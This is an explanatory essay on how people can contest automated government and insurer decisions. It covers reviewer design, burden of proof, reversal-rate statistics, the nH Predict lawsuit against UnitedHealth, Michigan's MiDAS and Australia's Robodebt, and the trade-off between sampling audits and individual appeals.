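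In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that most assign people an oversight task that the evidence suggests they cannot do. Such a policy can make a flawed tool seem legitimate, because the agency can point to the human whenever someone objects. It also lets the agency and its supplier shift blame to the official who failed to catch the error. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

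De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, during a period when a technical fault caused the system to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They also relied on other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

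An appeal should resemble the hotline more than the mammogram experiment, because the claimant can bring facts the model lacked and argue that it is wrong. Green's evidence mostly concerns officials who check a stream of routine recommendations, so it is a weaker argument against appeals, but it applies fully to a reviewer who gets only the score and the original file. An agency can also easily produce the evidence he demands by giving its reviewers a set of old cases, some with planted errors, and counting how many of the errors they correct.

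### Choices in designing a review

A colleague of the original decision maker can review a case quickly and knows the program well, but has the same manager and similar habits. An outside tribunal is more independent but slower and more expensive. A sensible compromise is a quick internal review that the person may skip, followed by an independent hearing. Landau and colleagues recommend training for the judges and officials who hear appeals, so they can recognize the typical faults of automated systems.

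The reviewer should read the evidence and write down a provisional view before she sees the model's score. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record their own finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Writing first therefore makes reviewers more independent of the model, but not necessarily more accurate. That trade-off seems fair in an appeal, because the model has already influenced the original decision. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made participants think before accepting advice reduced overreliance on it, though participants liked those designs least.

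Reviewers also need a rule on when they may depart from the score. Complete discretion could bring back the differences between regions that worried the Australian government. A better rule would let reviewers depart from the score whenever they can justify doing so in writing under the legal standard. It would also require written reasons for upholding the score, which the rule for Britain's removal tool does not.

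An override rate near zero is a warning sign, but an accurate model would also produce one. The planted errors would help show whether reviewers are missing mistakes or have few to correct. A review fails more clearly when staff run the same model on the same file. Landau and colleagues want agencies to keep old versions so that they can reproduce any decision. This helps establish what happened, but a faithful rerun gives the same answer by design, so it cannot count as a second opinion.

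The burden of proof can decide a case when the records are poor. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income and left them to disprove the resulting debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. It would be fairer for the person to raise a specific doubt and for the organization, which holds most of the records, to prove the disputed point. A reviewer can still reasonably ask the claimant for facts that only she knows.

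Continuing payments during an appeal matters most to people with no savings, which was the concern behind Goldberg. Medicaid recipients can usually keep their benefits if they appeal before a cut takes effect, but the state may try to recover the cost if they lose. That risk may stop someone with a good case from appealing. An agency could promise to recover money only from people who appealed dishonestly. Someone refused a loan has no payments to continue, but the lender could keep her application open on the original terms during the appeal.

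### Deadlines and default outcomes

Deadlines should bind both sides, and there should be a consequence when the organization misses one. The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compared existing procedures, using four examples from very different disputes. They looked at whether the law sets detailed steps or a general standard, and whether it gives the person a substantive right as well as a process.

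| Model | Steps | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card billing disputes | Detailed: the customer has 60 days to object, and the issuer must settle the matter within two billing cycles and at most 90 days | The law defines billing errors and requires their correction |
| US copyright takedowns | Detailed: the platform removes the material, the user objects, and the platform restores it unless the complainant sues | The platform does not decide who is right |
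| Automated decisions under the GDPR | A general right to contest, with few details | No right to a particular result |
| Europe's "right to be forgotten" in search results | Mostly left to the search engine | A right to removal, balanced against the public interest |

Detailed steps are easy to enforce and keep the cost of handling many disputes low, but they suit simple disputes best. A general standard can handle Ines's term contracts or Daniel's unusual pay, though it lets the organization design the process for challenging its own decisions. For learned categories, it would make sense to combine the card rules' fixed deadlines with a general standard for the decision. While a card dispute is open, the issuer may not try to collect the disputed amount, so an American who objects to a $40 charge gets more procedural protection than Ines does over a $9,000 loan.

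### Help for people who cannot argue alone

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala et al., 2024) examines how people pursue land ownership claims in rural India and affordable housing in US cities. People often found their formal rights hard to use without intermediaries such as lawyers and nonprofit staff. The paper describes this help as "accompaniment", a term from global health for staying with someone through whatever the process turns out to require. A helpline or a clearer form covers only a small part of that work.

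They also argue that the system itself should do more to prevent wrongful denials and make challenges easier to start. An agency could, for example, phone people before a large cut takes effect and open a review if they object. The study was qualitative, so it does not show how many more people would win with such help. But their argument is consistent with the evidence from Idaho, where most of one coordinator's clients could not read the notice. In Australia, the Older Persons Advocacy Network has asked for independent advocates to have a role in the new referral route.

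### Planning for appeals before choosing a system

Many of these features are hard to add later. Australia may need new legislation to restore a power that its earlier guidance had assumed. Landau and colleagues therefore want agencies to consider contestability when they decide whether to automate. If a decision can harm someone, designers should choose a technique that that person or their representative can understand. Agencies should test the appeal process on realistic cases before launch, include the people affected and their lawyers in the design, and forbid contractors from using trade secrecy to block a challenge.

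They also recommend an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system that turns out not to be contestable. Agencies are most likely to neglect this recommendation, because by then they have spent the money and perhaps dismissed the staff who did the work before. The recommendations built on a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They have no legal force of their own, although the constitutional duties behind many of them remain.

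### One appeal, from letter to decision

Walter, a hypothetical 79-year-old, receives 30 hours of home care a week. State law entitles him to the care he needs to live safely at home. On March 2 he gets a letter saying that his hours will fall to 18 on March 16. A neural network has read his assessment and care records, and the agency has used a probe to identify the category that mattered. The letter describes it this way: "You used much less paid care than we approved. People with this pattern usually need fewer hours."

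Walter asks for a review on March 9, so his 30 hours continue. The agency assigns him an advocate and sends the advocate his file. The file correctly lists his use last year as only 14 hours a week, but it also lists him as living with his daughter, who moved away in January. The advocate obtains the care company's log and finds that the company repeatedly had no worker to send. His daughter had been filling in.

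The reviewer reads the assessment, a doctor's letter and the log, then talks to Walter at his kitchen table. He needs 7 hours a week for washing and dressing, 10.5 for using the toilet and moving around safely, 7 for meals, and 3.5 for cleaning and shopping. She writes down 28 hours and only then opens the model's result. At her request, the agency's engineers reproduce the original decision and run two variations. What Walter gets would depend on her powers:

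| What the reviewer may do | Weekly hours |
|---|---|
| Run the same model on the same file | 18 |
| Correct the entry about his daughter and rerun the model | 20 |
| Also remove the "low use of paid care" category | 26 |
| Apply the legal standard to all the evidence | 28 |

The agency argues that the category is sound because people who use little of their approved care tend to need less. The reviewer can accept that this is true in general and still find that the category does not fit Walter, whose low use came from a shortage of workers. If the log had recorded that he kept sending workers away because he was managing well, the same category might have supported a cut.

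She must also be able to reject the figure of 26 hours. It comes from a model whose training data may contain many other people with the same shortage, and the law requires a decision based on what Walter needs, not on the model's output with one category removed. She orders 28 hours, and her letter explains why she gave the log more weight than the pattern and why he gets two hours fewer than before. Walter can appeal that reduction to a tribunal. Her order covers only his case, so she sends the finding about missing workers to the team responsible for the model.

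## Reading appeal outcomes and correcting the category for everyone

Other people may have lost hours, as Walter did, because their care workers failed to turn up, and most of them will never appeal. The agency can use the appeals it receives to look for these people, provided it doesn't treat those appeals as a fair sample of all its decisions.

### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims in a year. People appeal 1,000 of the refusals, an appeal rate of 1%, and reviewers reverse 800, a reversal rate of 80%. Even if the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, nobody has checked the other 99,000 cases:

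lowest possible share of wrong refusals = 800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.8%

highest possible share of wrong refusals = (800 + 99,000) ÷ 100,000 = 99.8%

We therefore cannot conclude from these figures that the agency is wrong 80% of the time or that it is right 99.2% of the time. The true error rate could be higher or lower than the 80% reversal rate. As in Idaho, the people who ask for a review may have the strongest cases, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But people who are very ill, or who cannot read the letter, may not appeal even when their case is strong.

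A random sample of the unappealed cases greatly narrows the range of possible error rates. Suppose independent reviewers reassess 400 of the 99,000 and find that 40 refusals, or 10%, were wrong. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the agency probably made between 7,000 and 12,800 mistakes in the unappealed cases. Adding the 800 reversals gives an overall error rate between 7.8% and 13.6%. The sample requires fewer than half as many reviews as the agency already carries out on appeal.

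Reviewers have to reassess the sampled cases properly. If they see only the original file, they will miss errors like Walter's, which was discovered because his advocate obtained the care company's log. The agency should also mix in some approved claims and hide the original results, so that reviewers don't know what their employer decided.

A learned category that affects few refusals may need its own sample. If it affected one refusal in 50, a general sample of 400 refusals would include about eight such cases, too few to show whether the category works.

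### Figures from health, welfare, asylum and credit

Some of the best recent figures concern Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that about half of Medicare's members choose. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part. The table compares Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare, which the government runs, and with British asylum decisions, using long-run figures from the House of Commons Library. The last column repeats the calculation above.

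| Decisions | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 (4.1 million denials) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 (72,029 denials) | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |
| British asylum claims, 2004 to 2021 | About three-quarters | Almost one-third | About 25% to 50% |

The asylum range is much narrower because so many people appealed. The asylum reversal rate is much stronger evidence of widespread error than the Medicare Advantage rate, even though it is less than half as high.

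A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document the doctor later supplied. The appeal rules also matter. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and federal inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers check more carefully at the first stage.

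That may help explain the newer figures in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it is not necessarily a fall from 80.7%. Insurers must now publish percentages but not the counts behind them, so an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals doesn't have to disclose whether it received any.

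In the US, 36% of applicants for disability benefits were approved at first and 59% were approved eventually, so about 36% of those refused at first were later approved. Some of them had become sicker or found new medical evidence in the meantime.

For credit reports, the best evidence comes from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, which avoided the selection problem by recruiting 1,001 consumers and helping them check their files. Of these, 262 disputed something, and the credit bureaus changed the reports of 206, which is 79% of those who filed disputes and 21% of everyone in the study. The corrections moved about 5% of participants into a better risk tier, which might have got them a cheaper loan.

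None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not. They are baselines showing that human and paper-based processes produce many reversible refusals even without a learned category.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known statistic about AI and appeals is the "90% error rate" of a program called nH Predict. It comes from Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, a lawsuit that families filed in Minnesota in November 2023 against the largest Medicare Advantage insurer.

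According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to predict how long the patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The group of "similar patients" is a learned category. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction to decide when to stop paying, told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined those who did not. They also say the company refused to show patients their reports, on the grounds that the information was proprietary.

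UnitedHealth denies this. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) quotes the company as saying that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps it tell families and providers what care a patient may need.

#### Where the 90% comes from

The plaintiffs allege that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of denials on appeal. They allege this "upon information and belief", meaning they believed it but did not yet have proof. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole market, not just its own plans.

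Even if the figure is right, it is the reversal rate only among people who appealed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% is doubtful too, because the plaintiffs took it from a KFF study of marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval in 2024, although that figure covers many treatments besides nursing care.

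A reversal also does not show what part the software played. The reviewer may have disagreed with the prediction or with a doctor who ignored it, or may have received a page of notes that was missing earlier. The company's records might not settle this either, because if staff end coverage on the predicted day and most patients then go home, the model will look very accurate whatever care the patients needed. A better test would be to have independent doctors examine a random sample of patients on the day their coverage ended.

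#### What appeals did for the plaintiffs

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility in July 2022, about two and a half weeks after he began physical therapy. He appealed repeatedly and lost, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Anyone who measured accuracy by appeal results would count the denial as correct.

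Glennette Kell won her appeal but gained little from it. UnitedHealth ended her coverage on September 16, 2023, while metal pins held her leg immobile. An independent reviewer reversed the denial on September 27, but the company had sent her a second denial the day before, and it notified her of another on October 5. This time her appeal failed, and she paid about $10,000 to stay. A table of outcomes would record one reversal and one upheld denial, but would not show that the company had issued a new denial before the first was reversed.

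The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth has a policy of issuing new denials after successful appeals. They also allege that it usually gives in when a case reaches a judge, so that nobody reaches the highest level of appeal. UnitedHealth denies both claims but admits that the reviewers can overturn denials and reinstate benefits in individual cases. The plaintiffs add that those reviewers have no power to stop the company from using the software.

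#### The court's rulings and the disclosure order

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed part of the case to proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He dismissed most of the state-law claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them (DLA Piper, *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed*, 2025). He kept two contract claims and excused the plaintiffs from finishing every stage of appeal first. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Either side could win on that point whether or not nH Predict is accurate.

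UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first round of evidence to the named plaintiffs, but the court refused. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins then required the company to hand over:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, before the company began using the tool
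- performance and disciplinary records of the staff who recommend how much care to cover
- records of its AI Review Board and of government investigations
- documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, the developer

The company may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines on which nH Predict is based. The plaintiffs can therefore learn how staff used the prediction but may be unable to test whether it was accurate. Elkins also cited a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company adopted the tool. That increase does not show how many denials were wrong.

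Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that UnitedHealth received an extra month, until April 29, to produce tens of thousands of documents. The parties then argued about how to measure the loss. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families' lawyers say that one measure is the extra premium members paid for a physician's review they did not get. That theory could compensate every member without anyone working out whose care ended too soon. At a hearing on September 1, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth respond with a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved.

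No court has decided whether the allegations are true. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for permission to represent everyone affected, and schedules the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the court asked both sides to propose new ones. The outcome could matter beyond UnitedHealth. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that Humana used the same tool and faces a similar suit.

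### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan case, unlike the nH Predict case, includes a review of past decisions whether or not anyone had appealed them. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread those earnings evenly over the weeks and treat someone as having worked while claiming benefits.

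Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost his job and then claimed benefits for the remaining eight. His employer's figure and his own are both correct, but spreading his pay over all 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so he seems to have hidden $500 in each week that he claimed.

The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If he did not answer within about ten days, the system could find him guilty of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. He then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take his wages and tax refunds. He had 30 days to appeal a decision that he might not have seen. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people faced fines as high as $100,000.

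Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that August. By then the fault had lasted 22 months despite individual appeals. When the agency reviewed its past findings, it concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The agency did not limit the review to people who had appealed, so these are error rates for all the findings it covered. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million more to settle a class action.

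Martin and colleagues describe MiDAS as AI-driven, but spreading a quarter's earnings over its weeks is a written rule rather than a learned one. The case therefore shows how automation can amplify the effects of a bad inference, but not how often learned categories are wrong.

### Robodebt

The year after Michigan stopped, Australia launched Robodebt, a scheme based on nearly the same inference. It compared the annual income in people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the agency had no payslips, it could divide the annual figure by 26. A student who earned A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then received benefits until the end of June would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights for which she had truthfully reported no income.

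Here appeals exposed the fault early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, began ruling that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his decisions in a higher forum, where it might have lost publicly. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not cite them. Successful claimants had their own debts set aside or sent back for recalculation, but the agency went on averaging everyone else's income for more than two and a half years.

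Madeleine Masterton took the issue to the Federal Court in 2019, but the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Deanna Amato's case succeeded that November, when the government conceded that averaging had not established her debt. By then it had stopped relying on averages alone. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that. The government refunded the money and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

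Masterton's case shows why a high reversal rate can be a bad sign. An organization that expects to lose can give in to each person who complains and keep using the category on everyone else. The Lokken plaintiffs also allege this, but they have not yet proved it.

### Choosing a correction

Suppose that after a successful challenge, Walter's agency finds that it cut the hours of 3,000 people because of "low use of paid care". Sixty of them appealed and 45 (75%) won, compared with 20% of appeals against other cuts. The agency then reassesses a random 300 of the remaining 2,940 and finds that 120 of those cuts (40%) were wrong. That implies that about 1,000 to 1,350 of the people who didn't appeal also had their hours wrongly cut.

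| Correction | Whom it would help | What it could leave wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the record | Walter, whose file still said that he lived with his daughter | Everyone whose file was accurate |
| Change the threshold | People close to the cutoff | The ranking, which still treats missed visits as a sign of good health |
| Drop the category | Future claimants with unreliable care companies | Other inputs that carry the same information |
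| Retrain the model | Future claimants, if the new training data are better | Old mistakes that remain in the data |
| Reopen past cases | The people whose hours the agency has already cut | Future decisions, unless the agency also changes the model |

An analyst can drop a category from a scorecard by deleting one line. But a neural network may reconstruct the category from gaps in the visit records, so the agency would have to retest the network to see whether people with missed visits still scored lower.

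Retraining can introduce a new error. If the agency corrects only the 45 cases that people won, and nearly all of those people had a relative or an advocate, the network may learn that people with a relative listed on their file need more care. The agency should therefore include the 300 sampled cases and give them enough weight to represent the people who did not appeal. It should also compare the old and new decisions for everyone, because retraining may lower some awards that were correct.

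Reopening old cases is the only correction that makes up for what people have already lost. An agency that kept the old model could rerun all 3,000 decisions without the category and start with those that change. It should not stop there, because a rerun can still fall short. Walter's gave him 26 hours, two fewer than he needed. The agency also should not make people apply, since those who missed the first deadline are likely to miss the next one. It could restore everyone's previous hours at once and then reassess each person.

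Changing the threshold is the right fix when the ranking is sound but the organization has misjudged how serious its mistakes are. If Ines's bank found that many people scoring 0.77 repaid, it could lower its threshold to 0.75. It would also approve more bad loans, which a shareholder might reasonably question.

### Quality sampling or individual appeals

The Michigan and Australian cases support an old argument that appeals are a poor way to improve a large system. In 1974 the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that welfare agencies needed management and quality control more than additional hearings, because too few people appeal and their cases are not typical. Martin and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards for AI should match the risk, as in Mathews. They object to rules that impose the same notices, consultations and opt-outs on every use of AI, from software that reads scanned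 forms to software that denies claims.

They point out that existing human systems are often dreadful. Before the pandemic, states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but the rate fell below 60% when applications surged. In 2022, nearly half of denials in SNAP, the US food assistance program, were incorrect or lacked proper notice. That figure is another baseline for human decisions, though it includes some denials that may have been right but came with a defective notice. If many claimants opted out of even trivial software, the agency would have to run two systems, and everybody would wait longer. Martin and colleagues recommend that staff regularly check a random sample of a system's results for accuracy and fairness, especially where the system strongly influences the decision.

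The numbers support them if the aim is to correct as many errors as possible. In the opening example, 1,000 appeals corrected 800 refusals. If 24 of the 40 mistakes in the sample of 400 came from one category, that would suggest about 5,900 wrong refusals in that category among the unappealed cases, and the agency could reverse them together. But the sample itself corrects only 40 refusals, and correcting the rest depends on managers who are willing to act on bad news about their own program.

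From about 2003 to 2016, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals checked a random 5% of its judges' draft decisions. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases and found that the checks did not appreciably change how often veterans appealed or won. Internal records suggested that the program had become a way to report high accuracy figures, which discouraged reviewers from finding mistakes. Daniel Ho, who knows from this study how badly such checks can fail, also argues for sampling in his paper with Martin.

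Defenders of appeals also argue that being right on average does not help a person who received a wrong decision. In the example, an unappealed refusal has about a 0.4% chance of entering the sample. People want someone to listen to them and give a reason, and an agency that offers only audits treats them as data about its own performance. This argument from dignity would hold even if appeals never improved the system.

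Appeals can also expose faults that nobody knew to look for. Random samples are good for measuring a known kind of error, but identifying a new kind often takes a complaint from an affected person with evidence. For example, an auditor who accepted Robodebt's use of averaging would have found that the scheme usually divided annual income by 26 correctly, but a claimant with her old payslips could see that the result was absurd.

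When a decision can take away someone's income or care, it is hard to justify cutting appeals to pay for audits. For software that sorts mail, auditing a sample of cases is probably enough. An agency can also use appeals to guide audits at little cost by recording which category each reversal concerned and sampling the unappealed cases in any category whose decisions are repeatedly reversed.

Someone must also be able to make the agency act on appeal outcomes. The Florida and Tennessee injunctions each changed a whole program because the judges had power over more than one file, while Carney and Kell's reviewers could change only the file in front of them. In 2023 the Robodebt royal commission recommended publishing significant tribunal decisions on welfare and bringing them to the attention of the agencies' senior lawyers. A stronger rule would give an agency that loses a case about a category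 a fixed time to either appeal or stop using the category for anyone.
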